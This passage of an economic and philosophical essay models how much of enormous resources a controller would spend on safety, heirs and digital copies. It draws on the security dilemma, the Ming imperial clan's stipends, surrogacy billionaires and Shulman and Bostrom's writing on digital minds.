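Some dangers may remain however much a person spends. If these dangers add a fixed annual risk a, expected life is 1/(a + k/s), which cannot exceed 1/a. The table keeps k at $100 and sets a at one in 10,000.

| Yearly spending on safety | Expected life with no floor on risk | Expected life with the floor |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 years | 99 years |
| $100,000 | 1,000 years | 909 years |
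| $1 million | 10,000 years | 5,000 years |
| $10 million | 100,000 years | 9,091 years |
| $1 billion | 10 million years | 9,990 years |

Gains are almost proportional to spending until spending approaches k/a, which is $1 million here. Far beyond that, more spending brings hardly any gains. As spending grows, the curvature rises towards 2, the value at which the ruler gave away nearly everything.

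How soon the gains from spending on safety level off depends on the floor, the lowest risk of death that money can achieve. Accidents and homicide kill roughly 7 in 10,000 Americans a year, so a person who could die of nothing else would live about 1,400 years on average. But money can buy safer vehicles and quieter places to live, so today's rate is not a true floor. If the floor were one in a trillion a year, the gains would stay almost proportional to spending until it approached $100 trillion a year.

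Safety could also take far fewer resources than k/s implies. Suppose a garden has a 10 per cent chance of destruction each year, and its owner keeps identical gardens so far apart that no ordinary disaster could strike two of them. With six gardens, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is one in a million. With twelve, it is one in a trillion. An owner content with ten stars could reach that level of safety with twelve copies, or 120 stars. Further gardens would add almost nothing, because the remaining danger would come from events that destroy them all together. A living body is harder to protect this way than a garden.

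### Saving for a bad year

People also save because their future income is uncertain, which economists call precautionary saving. Someone with an η of 2 who receives 100 this year and is certain to receive 100 next year saves nothing, if savings earn no interest and the person is not impatient. If next year's income is instead equally likely to be 50 or 150, the average is the same, but they save about 15. An extra unit is worth four times as much to them at an income of 50 as at 100, and almost half as much at 150, so the possible loss raises the value of saving more than the possible gain lowers it.

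Someone who could lose half their income saves 15 per cent of it, whatever their level of wealth. If someone with an income of 1,000 can still lose or gain only 50, they save about 2, or 0.2 per cent. People with huge budgets therefore save a steady share as a precaution only if their possible losses grow with the budget. Losses from confiscation grow in this way, unlike medical bills, but an enemy who seized a controller's income might seize the savings too.

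Insurance can protect against large losses with smaller reserves than each owner would need alone. At an η of 2, someone with a 1 per cent chance of losing nine-tenths of a fortune would pay as much as 8 per cent of it to remove the risk. If a hundred equally rich owners face that risk independently, they can expect one loss between them, which a contribution of about 1 per cent each would cover. This fails if one disaster hits all of them, or if the danger comes from another member of the pool.

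### Two armed neighbours

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz used the term "security dilemma" for the problem that measures one side takes to protect itself can threaten another. The idea is older. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes reasons that anyone who distrusts others does best to master as many of them as possible, until nobody left is strong enough to be dangerous. He thinks even people who would be happy within modest bounds have to expand, because some others conquer for pleasure and defence alone would not hold them off for long. He adds that no fixed number of defenders is enough, since the number a group needs depends on the enemy it fears.

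The contest formula for prestige also describes this problem, except that the prize is now everything the two sides have not spent on arms. If two owners have 100 stars each, spend 10 each on arms and fight, the winner takes the remaining 180, so each can expect 90. But an owner who spent 50 against the other's 10 would have a five-in-six chance of winning 140 stars, and could expect about 117. Both must spend 50 before neither can gain by changing its own spending. Each can then expect 50 stars, and together they have used up half of what they owned.

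The same calculation gives half at any scale, so two owners with a galaxy each would both put 50 billion stars into weapons. The result is also the same whatever they want the stars for, so an owner who meant to leave the whole galaxy to strangers would have to arm as heavily as one who wanted it for monuments. Protecting the strangers' share is impartial spending, but the strangers still lose the stars that go into weapons.

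### Guards, informers and armies

Khan reports in *The warfare state* that Song China, an unusually civilian dynasty, put about 80 per cent of its budget into the military, and that most Roman imperial spending probably went on the legions. Those armies also protected millions of subjects and conquered land, so the figures overstate what emperors spent on their own safety. The pay of the praetorian guard, the force closest to the Roman emperor, is a better clue to how much emperors feared for themselves. According to *The Imperial finances* (2008), the guard earned considerably more than ordinary legionaries.

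A ruler who spends a lot on security may still not feel safe. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, points out that neither force nor money can tell dictators whether their subjects really support them. Frightened subjects hide their discontent, so a more powerful dictator may have more reason to be afraid. In late 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu was visibly shocked when a crowd that officials had assembled in Bucharest jeered his speech, and he was dead within four days.

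*Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) models this. Popular rulers always hear cheers, and unpopular ones hear them more often when the regime is more repressive. If a ruler starts with a 40 per cent chance of being popular, hearing cheers raises that chance to 87 per cent when only a tenth of unpopular rulers would hear them, but to just 43 per cent when nine-tenths would.

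Moderately repressive rulers in the model sometimes trust the cheers and lose power. Very repressive ones always mobilise their forces, whether or not there is a threat, and always survive. Mobilising costs them little because the security forces are already on the payroll. Their fear leads to permanent spending, but nothing in the model makes that spending grow without limit.

East Germany shows that surveillance can take little labour. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) puts the number of informers for the Stasi, the secret police, at about 189,000 in 1989, or one person in 100. They kept their ordinary jobs, so their spying took much less than 1 per cent of the country's work. The surveillance did not keep the regime in power, and the damage it did to everyone else was larger than the labour it used. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) compared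 places on either side of district borders, where the density of informers differed for administrative reasons. Raising the density by a little over a third of the average lowered people's monthly incomes after reunification by 84 euros and reduced their trust in strangers.

### A controller without a rival

Someone who controlled everything would have nobody to arm against, and Hobbes's argument for seeking more power to stay safe stops at that point. Some historical evidence supports this. In *From the ‘Great Convergence’ to the ‘First Great Divergence’*, Scheidel (2007) contrasts Rome with the evenly matched Chinese states that fought one another until 221 BC. The winner, Qin, reorganised its whole society for war and reputedly raised forces of hundreds of thousands. Rome rarely faced an equal after 202 BC, and it conquered on the same scale with much less reorganisation.

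Rome's emperors kept paying for the legions even when they had no equal abroad. Part of the danger to them came from the army itself, which had become independent enough under the late Republic to produce warlords and then a military monarchy. Protectors can turn on the person they protect, as in 1984, when the guard responsible for Cameroon's president attempted a coup against him. Spending more may not help. *Strength in Numbers?* (Dragu and Gieczewski, 2024) shows in a model how higher security spending can go with a weaker ability to repress when the security services are corrupt. Machines might remove this problem for a controller who could be certain of their loyalty.

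Several controllers could set up a shared guarantee instead. Hobbes wanted everyone to hand their strength to one common power, because he thought agreements without force behind them were only words. He also warned that small groups are insecure, since a slight addition to one side can decide the outcome. Any two of three controllers can combine against the third, but two among ten thousand of similar strength would make little difference. Mutual protection may therefore work better among many controllers, although a truce over rank was easier to keep among a few.

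Protection also becomes cheap if defence is easier than attack. Let an owner with B stars spend x of them on defence, and let an attacker have to spend D stars to overcome each one. Attacking stops being worthwhile once D·x is at least as large as the B − x stars left to capture, so the owner needs

x = B/(1 + D)

| Stars needed to overcome one star of defence | Share of holdings that deters attack |
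|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 0.0001% |

The share doesn't fall as holdings grow, but an owner who has reached it wants no more. Nobody knows what D would be between stars. Distance should help the defender, who can see a fleet coming and doesn't have to move anything. The expansion of the universe will eventually carry distant groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, and their owners would then need no defence against each other. If attack is easier than defence, though, an owner of ten stars might be safer than the owner of a galaxy, who has more to steal. The galaxy's owner would then have a selfish reason to give most of it away, unless the recipients became a threat.

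### Using reserves up or setting them aside

Some safety spending uses up resources, such as the fuel a fleet burns or the years a guard works at a gate, while other spending only sets them aside. For example, a star like the Sun shines for about ten billion years, so an owner who keeps it untouched as a reserve for a million years loses one ten-thousandth of its output. Other people could live on that light in the meantime if the owner trusted them to give it up in an emergency.

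It is less clear whether owners would release such reserves. They would have to know that the danger had passed, which dictators have trouble finding out. A controller without rivals might know, but the kings in *Of the Difference of Manners* turned to fame and pleasure once they were secure, so freed resources could go to other selfish desires. Some harms also outlast the danger. Districts with more Stasi informers were still poorer and less trusting long after the informers stopped reporting in 1989. An owner who never feels safe will keep the reserve until death and leave it to heirs.

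## Provision for descendants

Some wealth reaches heirs only because its owner died before using it, but many people want to leave something to their descendants. That desire could outgrow their other desires, since a family can keep growing long after its founder dies. It counts as self-interested here because a parent would not be content to see the inheritance go to a stranger's child. How much wealth it would absorb depends on why people want to provide for heirs.

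### Why people leave wealth to heirs

One reason is that parents care how well their children will live. Becker and Barro (1988), in *A Reformulation of the Economic Theory of Fertility*, build this into what they call a dynastic utility function. In simplified form it is

U₀ = v(c₀) + a(n) · n · U₁

Here v(c₀) is the satisfaction parents get from their own consumption, n is the number of children, U₁ is how well each child's life goes, and a(n) is how much the parents care about each child. The children care about their own children in the same way, so U₁ depends on how well the grandchildren's lives go, and the parents indirectly care about every later generation. Heckman (2020) explains in lecture notes on Becker's work that a(n) also sets the rate at which the parents discount later generations.

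In the model, concern for each child can fall as the number of children, n, rises, in proportion to n^(−d), where d is usually between 0 and 1. If a good life costs the same for every child and a founder can have as many children as they can pay for, the founder's satisfaction from the children grows as n^(1−d), a desire with curvature d. If d is 0, the desire is linear and no budget satisfies it. If d is 0.5, the ruler with $100 trillion would spend everything on children, while the owner of a galaxy would spend a tiny share.

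Other parents may simply enjoy giving. Their satisfaction then depends on the size of the gift, not on how many heirs share it or what they do with it. In 2004 the economist Mariacristina De Nardi used this kind of motive to explain how the largest fortunes build up over generations. In her model, bequests are a luxury, meaning their share of the budget rises as people get richer.

Suppose a person leaves nothing until they have $100,000 to spend on themselves, and above that leaves 80 cents of each further dollar. They would leave 72 per cent of $1 million and almost exactly 80 per cent of $1 billion. The share levels off because the utility of spending and the utility of leaving wealth have the same curvature, and it would shrink if the person also had a linear desire to help strangers. At a curvature of 2, with the usual weight on impartial spending, the ruler who kept about $450,000 for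 themselves would leave about $1.4 million to their heirs. A desire can therefore take a rising share of spending at household incomes and still take almost none of a very large budget.

A founder might also want only for the family name to last, which takes surprisingly few heirs. If men average two surviving sons each, and the number varies at random, the male line of any one son dies out about 20 per cent of the time. The lines of ten sons would all die out only about once in eight million cases, unless a single disaster or enemy struck them together. Further sons would add almost nothing to the name's chance of surviving. But if men average only one son each, every line eventually dies out, so the founder also has to care how many children the descendants have.

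### Ten billion descendants

Suppose a founder has three children who survive and have three children each, and so on. The tenth generation has 59,049 people and the twenty-first has about 10.5 billion, more than are alive today. If a generation takes 30 years, the twenty-first is born a little over 600 years after the founder.

A child shares half of the founder's genes by descent, a grandchild a quarter, and someone in the twenty-first generation about one two-millionth. But with each generation the number of descendants triples while the relatedness of each one halves, so their total relatedness grows by half. By the twenty-first generation, it equals the relatedness of about 10,000 children. A founder who cared about descendants strictly in proportion to shared genes would care more about that generation than about any earlier one.

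In practice the descendants would marry one another long before then, and the family would merge with the rest of humanity, so caring about one's descendants would be hard to distinguish from caring about everyone. Children also inherit DNA in long chunks, so only about one in 1,500 people in the twenty-first generation would carry any of the founder's DNA outside the sex chromosomes. But the Y chromosome passes almost whole from father to son, as surnames do in many countries, so a founder who cared only about the male line would see no dilution.

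If everyone has three children, total concern for each generation grows if each person counts for more than a third as much as their parent did, and shrinks if less. Becker and Barro's formula allows both. If an only child counts half as much as the founder and d is 0.5, total concern falls by about 13 per cent a generation. The tenth generation as a whole then counts for about a quarter as much as the founder, and the twenty-first for 5 per cent.

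Few people can name their great-great-grandparents, and it seems unlikely that many think much about the tenth generation after them. Many American states now let rich people set up trusts that run for centuries. These might reflect concern for distant descendants, but they also save a great deal of tax. Zhu Yuanzhang, who became the first emperor of China's Ming dynasty in 1368, certainly planned for distant descendants. He gave the branches founded by his sons twenty-character poems, in which each character supplied part of the name for one future generation.

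### The Ming imperial clan

Zhu Yuanzhang had 26 sons. In 1376 he set the income of a prince of the first rank at 50,000 shi of rice a year (a shi is about 100 litres), along with silk, salt and tea. In 1395 he cut this to 10,000 shi and fixed a lower rate for each lesser rank. A prince's eldest son inherited his title, and younger sons received a lower one. Ranks kept falling in later generations until the stipend reached 200 shi, which every further male descendant was to receive for life. Clansmen could not farm, trade or hold ordinary office, so they depended on the stipends.

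The table applies these rates to one prince whose male descendants all have three sons each.

| Generation after the prince | Men in that generation | Total stipends (shi) | Average per man (shi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 22,000 | 2,444 |
| 4 | 81 | 78,800 | 973 |
| 6 | 729 | 340,800 | 467 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 1,672,000 | 255 |

At first, the average stipend falls almost as fast as the family grows, much as relatedness does. Once most of the men are near the lowest rank, the average can hardly fall further, so the total paid in stipends grows nearly as fast as the family.

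The Ming imperial clan grew quickly. The official Xu Guangqi counted 58 members under the first emperor and 127 a few decades later. About 28,000 were alive in the late 1560s and at least 80,000 in 1604. In 1562 the censor Lin Run reported that the clan's stipends came to 8.53 million shi of grain a year, more than twice the 4 million that the provinces sent to feed the capital. Shanxi province kept 1.52 million shi of its tax grain and owed its clansmen 3.12 million.

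The land tax brought in roughly 27 million shi, and the clan's claims came to almost a third of that. The later Qing household's income was at most about 5 per cent of land tax revenue. The Ming emperors' relatives were therefore entitled to several times what a Chinese court needed for itself.

The state never paid all of this. Ha's *Poverty in the Imperial Clan* (2026) analyses 143 petitions for higher stipends made between 1411 and 1490. Emperors had converted much of the stipends into worthless paper money, and most petitioners asked for rice instead, citing inflation, larger households and the cost of ceremonies. The court offered temporary grants and paid some stipends in silver, but lower-ranking clansmen stayed poor. In 1490 the court banned the petitions without fixing the system.

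The founder of the Ming dynasty sent his sons to the border to defend it, but imperial relatives became a danger when they went unpaid. Gu (2016), in *The Clan Predicament and Northern Crisis of the Ming Dynasty*, describes how the government fell behind on both clan stipends and soldiers' pay along the northern border, and how each shortage made the other worse. In the 1540s Zhu Chongzhuo, a clansman in the garrison city of Datong, plotted a rebellion that failed only through an accident.

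Later reforms scaled back the promise itself. The court cut the rates in the 1560s. Under the Wanli emperor (r. 1572–1620) it also tightened succession, so that when a lesser prince inherited a great title from a relative, his younger sons no longer rose in rank with him. Near the end of the dynasty, which fell in 1644, the court let clansmen take other jobs and sit the civil service examinations, a change Ha considers the most significant of the reforms.

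The founder's rule providing for distant descendants stayed in force, but his successors did not share his concern for them. To a sixteenth-century emperor, most clansmen were remote cousins, and he had armies to pay. The clan therefore shows how large descendants' claims can grow and how readily the people in charge will reduce their value.

### Dynasties with few heirs

The Ottoman sultans, by contrast, limited the number of men in their dynasty. From the fifteenth century their law allowed a new sultan to kill his brothers, and Mehmed III had 19 of them killed in 1595. After that the dynasty mostly confined princes to the palace, where they could not father children unless they became sultan. The family stayed so small that when Murad IV died in 1640, his brother Ibrahim was the only male left.

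The sultans wanted to prevent civil wars and the division of the empire, and had little interest in saving money on relatives. But one effect was that provision for male heirs never became a large part of the budget. The dynasty still lasted more than 600 years with very few people to carry its founder's name, though in 1640 its survival depended on one man's life.

### Harems and surrogates

Confining princes limited the number of heirs but not the size of the sultans' own households. In the 1980s the anthropologist Laura Betzig compared about a hundred societies and argued that men with more power over others generally used it to get more wives and father more children. If she is right, a controller might want children as earlier rulers did, and would have far more resources to spend on them.

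The best-studied ruler of this kind is Moulay Ismail of Morocco, who reigned from 1672 to 1727. In 1704 a French diplomat, Dominique Busnot, reported that he had 600 sons by four wives and 500 concubines. Oberzaucher and Grammer (2014), in *The Case of Moulay Ismael*, estimated that this implied about 1,171 children in 32 years, including the concubines' daughters, whom midwives killed at birth. They simulated the harem to test whether this was possible. With all constraints included, he would have needed to have sex 0.83 to 1.63 times a day, depending on the model of conception.

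In the simulation, his reproduction saturated at a harem of 65 to 110 women, beyond which his own physical capacity limited the number of children. Nearly four-fifths of the harem or more therefore added nothing to his number of descendants. Oberzaucher and Grammer suggest that he may have wanted to keep those women away from other men, which would make much of the harem a matter of rank or power.

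Many of a ruler's children also died young. *The offspring sex ratio at birth*, a study of Fath-Ali Shah of Persia (r. 1797–1834), puts the number of his children at 260, 101 of whom outlived him. Nobody knows how the chroniclers collected these figures.

Sperm donation and surrogacy let a person have more children than one body could bear. Fortune (2025) reported that Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, planned to divide $13.9 billion equally among at least 106 children, most of them conceived from his sperm donations. Each would get about $132 million, but not for 30 years, because Durov wants them to live like normal people first.

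*The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025) describes men who pay for large families. Xu Bo, who made his money in video games, told a Los Angeles judge in 2023 that he hoped to have about 20 American-born sons to take over his business. Several of his children were already living with nannies in California, and he hadn't met them. His company said on social media that he had more than 100 children through surrogacy. It later said that only 12 of them were born in the United States (Burleigh, 2026, *Chinese billionaire who has fathered more than 100 children*).

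Xu wanted heirs to succeed him. Wang Huiwu, an education executive, paid for ten daughters whom he hoped to marry to powerful men, according to people close to his company. These plans resemble a wish for power or a lasting name more than a parent's concern for how each child's life goes.

These men could afford more children. A child through American surrogacy costs up to $200,000, so 100 children would cost up to $20 million, less than 2 per cent of Xu's $1.1 billion fortune. But a judge refused to recognise Xu as the legal parent of the children he was then seeking. The founder of a chain of fertility clinics asked a businessman who wanted more than 200 children at once how he planned to raise them, and turned him away when he gave no answer. A controller with machines to raise children and no courts to answer to would face neither obstacle.

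Such families are rare. Forbes counted about 3,000 billionaires in 2025, and these reports describe only half a dozen or so very rich men with ten or more children, including Elon Musk with 14. Most of the Chinese clients whom surrogacy professionals described to Long and colleagues wanted ordinary numbers of children. There may be more very large families than have been reported, because American surrogacy cases are usually private and clients can use several agencies. In CBS News' *U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency* (October 2026), the head of one agency said he hadn't known that Xu was building a huge family.

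### Fewer children and smaller inheritances

Most evidence suggests that the desire for descendants is limited. Thomas Malthus predicted around 1800 that people would have more children as their incomes rose. In lecture notes on Becker's theory, Heckman (2021) points out that this prediction did badly over the next two centuries, and that Malthus himself eventually revised it by supposing that tastes had shifted against children. Becker's explanation was that children also have a price, which includes parents' time, and that time costs more as wages rise.

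Falling birth rates also fit poorly with dynastic utility. If parents care about their children's lives almost as much as their own, having another child is much like living longer. Hall and Jones's reasoning about health would then imply that rich societies spend more and more on children as well as on medicine. Health spending has risen as this reasoning implies, but people are having fewer children.

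If people now have fewer children because of the money and time it takes to raise them, a controller might behave differently, because machines could do the work that takes up parents' time. In Becker and Barro's model, fertility rises with long-run interest rates and falls with faster technical progress, and an automated economy might have both high interest rates and fast progress. If people have fewer children because their tastes changed, making children easier to raise would have less effect.

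The very rich can pay other people to do much of the work of raising children, yet many still have small families. Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg have three children each. HELLO!'s *The harsh reasons Bill Gates, Mark Zuckerberg and more billionaires won't leave* (2026) includes both among rich people who don't plan to pass their fortunes on to their children. Gates has said that his children will get less than 1 per cent of his fortune, though for someone with $100 billion, 1 per cent is still $1 billion. A parent may stop there because they think more money would not help their children, or would even harm them, in which case the desire to provide for them has saturated.

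Selection could weaken this evidence. If a few founders want as many descendants as possible and pass that wish on, their families will outgrow the others, even if most people are content with two children. Christiano expected patient people to prevail in a similar way, and these families would gain from their numbers as well as their wealth. But each generation has to keep the wish, and the children of large families often choose small ones.

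### An estate or a stipend

Durov's will divides a fixed estate, so twice as many children would each get half as much. The Ming founder instead promised a stipend to each descendant, so the total cost nearly doubled when the number of descendants did.

Suppose the owner of a galaxy leaves the family a million stars, or 0.001 per cent of the total, and everyone in the family has three children. If the descendants share the stars equally, each of the 10.5 billion people in the twenty-first generation would have about a ten-thousandth of a star, which gives out roughly two billion times as much energy as humanity uses now. If the owner instead promises each living descendant a whole star, the twenty-fourth generation, about 700 years later, would need more stars than the galaxy has.

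A smaller promise delays this less than one might expect. If each descendant gets only as much energy as an average person uses today, the family needs the whole output of a Sun-like star by the forty-ninth generation and of the whole galaxy by the seventy-second, after about 2,200 years. Light takes around 100,000 years to cross a galaxy like the Milky Way, so the family would run out of reachable stars much earlier. Heirs who ran on computers could multiply even faster.

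The amount promised to each descendant matters much less than whether the total grows with the number of descendants. A founder who leaves a fixed estate can fully satisfy the desire to provide for heirs with a tiny fraction of the galaxy's resources. If the founder instead promises each descendant a stipend, spending on the family stops growing only if the descendants have fewer children or someone breaks the promise, as the Ming emperors did when they paid their relatives in depreciated paper money. If a controller left the payments to obedient machines, no successor could break the promise.

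## Longer lives, copies and other wants that grow with resources

Someone founding a family could also run on a computer and make copies of themselves instead of having children. Wants like this hardly matter to someone with a single human body, which can use few resources. A digital mind doesn't have this limit, because its owner can keep adding hardware to run it for longer, faster, at a larger size or in more places at once.

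Nobody knows whether a computer program could be conscious. If it can't, an owner who filled a galaxy with digital copies of themselves would have made copies that experience nothing.

### One star and 10²⁵ minds

An advanced civilisation could get roughly 10⁴² operations a second from a planet-sized computer powered by one star. A typical estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁷ operations a second or fewer, so one star could run about 10²⁵ human-scale digital minds. For a star like the Sun, that is about 40 watts each, somewhat less than the 100 watts a human body uses. The larger difference comes from the computer's ability to use nearly all of a star's light, while living people also need somewhere to live. An average star might support only about 10¹⁰ living people, but a million billion times as many digital minds.

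A galaxy of 100 billion stars could run 10³⁶ minds at once. An owner who wants one life would use the capacity for one mind and leave the rest for other people, while an owner who wants as many lives as possible would use all of it. This difference would remain even if either estimate were wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### A longer life and a faster one

Over its lifetime of ten billion years, a star like the Sun could power 10³⁵ mind-years, where a mind-year is one human-sized mind running at human speed for a year. If an owner could store the energy, twice the resources would give them twice as many years, so the desire for a longer life can be linear in resources. But a trillion years would take only one part in 10²³ of the star's lifetime output. Guarding the mind for that long might take far more resources than running it.

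Speed is another way to get more life. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire. They expect digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, and perhaps millions. At first, doubling the speed would take roughly twice the hardware. Near the limits of technology, each further increase would take more resources.

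A mind running a million times faster than a human one would experience a million years in each calendar year and use about 40 megawatts. Speed also lets someone experience more life before dying from a risk that money cannot remove. Someone with a yearly risk of death of one in 10,000 can expect to live 10,000 calendar years, which would feel like ten million years at a thousand times human speed.

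The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) doubts that a faster life is worth more to the person who lives it. In *Welfare and felt duration*, he considers a woman whose neural activity is known in enough detail to simulate her whole life, sometimes in under an hour and sometimes over decades. Each simulation feels the same from the inside, so many people conclude that its speed doesn't affect how well her life goes. If they are right, a person who lived a thousand such lives in a decade would gain a thousand times as much as someone who lived one.

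Mogensen replies that no good account of felt time supports this. On one account, time seems to slow down when thoughts speed up relative to outside events, as when a few seconds of a car accident feel like minutes. But he argues that faster thoughts don't in themselves make a pain worse, and he suspects the same is true of pleasures.

On another account, experience comes in separate frames, and time feels longer when more frames fit into a second. A faster mind could then gain pleasure only by filling any unconscious gaps between frames. If the gaps took up half the time, speed could at most double the amount of pleasure.

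Mogensen does not claim to have shown that clock time is what matters instead. His argument also concerns how good a life is. People may want speed for other reasons, such as having time to read every book, and would then use the resources even if he were right.

### Larger minds and super-beneficiaries

An owner might also want a larger mind, able to understand or feel more than any human can. No one knows whether twice the hardware would bring twice the satisfaction. Shulman and Bostrom consider a similar question about well-being in general. If well-being grows more slowly than the resources a mind uses, the best use of resources is a vast number of tiny minds, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds are better. They think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best.

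Suppose satisfaction grows with the square root of a mind's size. A mind that used a whole star, with 10²⁵ times the computing power of a brain, would have about three trillion times the satisfaction of a human. The same star could run 10²⁵ human-sized copies. An owner would prefer copies if they counted the copies' satisfaction as their own, and would otherwise prefer to grow.

Signals also take longer to cross a larger mind. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross a galaxy, so a mind spread across one could exchange signals between its two ends only about 50,000 times in ten billion years. Most of its thinking would have to happen locally, and it might be more like a society than a person. Shulman and Bostrom add that radical changes to a human mind could destroy the person's identity. Someone who wants to remain the same person may therefore stop expanding their mind long before they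 run out of hardware.

Making a mind's pleasures more intense might take fewer resources than making the mind larger. Shulman and Bostrom argue that evolution made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures because a few moments in a fire can deprive an animal of all its future offspring, while no single meal matters as much. An engineered mind might feel pleasures as strong as the worst pains, and this would take few extra resources if it required a different design but no more hardware.

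Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains so much from whatever others give up that maximising total well-being would mean giving it everything. Needing few resources to live, thinking fast and feeling intense pleasure could all help make a digital mind a super-beneficiary, and an uploaded human might gain some of the same advantages.

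A mind that turns resources into satisfaction efficiently can still be fully satisfied. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind whose only wish is that someone press a red button at least once, which a single press would satisfy. But efficiency can still raise the point at which selfish spending stops. If a ruler became a thousand times better at turning money into satisfaction, that point would rise from $200 billion to $200 trillion, twice the ruler's wealth, for an η of 1, and from $450,000 to about $14 million for an η of 2. However, if the ruler could make strangers a thousand times more efficient too, and cared about their well-being, the weight on impartial spending would rise by the same factor and the stopping point would not move.

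Shulman and Bostrom also compare three ways to divide all resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. Giving humans 0.01 per cent might be at least 90 per cent as good, from an ordinary human point of view, as giving them everything. This is plausible for desires that saturate quickly, since 0.01 per cent of a galaxy is still ten million stars. But a human who wants copies of themselves, and values each additional copy as much as the last, would get only 0.01 per cent of the value they could have had.

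### Whether copies are part of the self

In *New in Draft*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a billionaire who makes thousands of copies of herself, or even billions if they do not need expensive robot bodies. Copies could use far more resources than a single long or fast life.

| What the owner wants | Mind-years | Stars needed over their whole lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| One mind for 100 years | 100 | one part in 10³³ of a star |
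| One mind for ten billion years | 10¹⁰ | one part in 10²⁵ of a star |
| The same, at a million times human speed | 10¹⁶ | one part in 10¹⁹ of a star |
| 10²⁵ copies for ten billion years | 10³⁵ | 1 |
| 10³⁶ copies for ten billion years | 10⁴⁶ | 100 billion |

How many copies an owner wants depends on what the copies are for. An owner who wants backups as insurance needs only about a dozen, as with the duplicate gardens. An owner who thinks of copies as children has the same desires described for descendants. Only an owner who sees each copy as more of their own life has a new kind of reason to want as many as possible.

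One test of this last attitude is whether the owner would accept death as long as a copy lived on. An argument in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests that this could be reasonable. He imagined surgeons putting each half of a person's brain into a new body, so that two people wake up with the original's memories and character. They are two different people, so they can't both be identical to the original. Yet the original seems to have lost nothing that makes survival worth wanting. As *Algorithmic Idealism II* (2025) explains, Parfit concluded that psychological connections matter and strict identity does not.

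If Parfit is right, caring about a copy can be self-interest in much the same sense as caring about oneself next year. But his argument shows only that one copy would give the owner what ordinary survival gives, not that a thousand copies would give them a thousand times as much.

Other views put tighter limits on what copies can add. As *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes, Nozick thought that a later person is the same self as an earlier one only if they are the earlier person's best continuer, so extra copies would add nothing to the owner's own survival. David Lewis held that when one person splits into two, two people had shared the body all along, so each has only one life after the split. Noonan, in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, rejects the argument that splitting cases force us to give up basic ideas of everyday ethics, whichever of several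 such views we hold.

People without philosophical training often accept the conclusion these philosophers try to avoid. In studies by Weaver and Turri, people consistently judged that the same person was in two places at once. In other experiments, 1,525 people decided who should get compensation or an inheritance after an accident had split one person into two, and many said that both were the original. But someone can judge that a copy is the same person without wanting to pay for a billion copies.

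A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objects in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* (2020) that Shulman and Bostrom blur the difference between one individual who gains a great deal and many individuals who gain a great deal together. Their definition of a super-beneficiary concerns a single being, but the first way they list of becoming one is rapid reproduction. The difference matters even more for selfish spending, because a billion happy copies make their owner a billion times better off only if the copies' happiness is also the owner's.

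### What a second identical life adds

Even if a copy is the owner, running exactly the same life twice might add nothing. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues, however, that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. If there were only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain to the world. And in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure.

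Bostrom sets aside whether the experiences of two identical copies would belong to one person or two, so his argument doesn't show that an owner gains from a second identical life. Neither copy could tell from the inside whether the other existed. An owner who only wants their life to feel a certain way would gain nothing from a second copy, but one who wants as much of their own happiness as possible may keep wanting more copies.

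The number of experiences may not depend directly on the amount of hardware either. Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a conscious mind. If someone slid a sheet of insulation lengthwise through every wire and component, the machine would become two thinner computers running in step. He argues that it would then produce two streams of experience from the same copper. With imperfect insulation or unreliable parts, he thinks the number could be fractional. An owner who wanted as many experiences as possible would therefore build the thinnest circuits that worked.

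Owners who found exact repetition pointless could give each copy a different life. But the more those lives differed, the less alike the copies would be, and the less an owner might care about them. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Schwitzgebel suggests that "same person" will become a matter of degree if minds can be backed up and copied. An owner's concern for copies might then vary in degree too.

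How fast the value of further copies falls can determine whether an owner uses a galaxy for copies of themselves or for strangers. Suppose a stranger's life takes as many resources to run as a copy's, and the owner values it a billionth as much as their own first life. The owner would then prefer to support strangers once they value another copy less than a stranger's life.

- If every copy is worth as much to the owner as the first, they fill the galaxy with copies. They would do the same if they valued a stranger's life at 99 per cent of their own.
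- If the second copy is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on, they stop at a billion copies. Strangers get all but one part in 10²⁷ of the galaxy.

In the second case, a galaxy full of copies would be worth only about 83 times as much to the owner as a single copy.

### Galaxies as collector's items

Some people might want to own galaxies without using them. This desire is linear in resources if the owner cares only about how many galaxies they have. But collectors often want a complete set. Forethought gives the example of a multi-millionaire whose desire would be saturated once they owned every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar.

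A collector who wanted one galaxy of each main type, such as a spiral and an elliptical, would need only a handful. A collector who wanted every reachable galaxy would still want more after acquiring 19 billion, since the 2 × 10²¹ reachable stars would make about 20 billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each.

The strongest evidence that anyone wants to own things for the sake of owning them is that the very rich hold on to wealth they will never spend, although they may do so for power or safety. Owning a distant galaxy would give the owner very little control. If someone broke the owner's rules in a galaxy a billion light-years away, the news would take a billion years to arrive. The owner might have little more than a formal title, and might be content to let other people use the stars.

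### Years far ahead and stars far away

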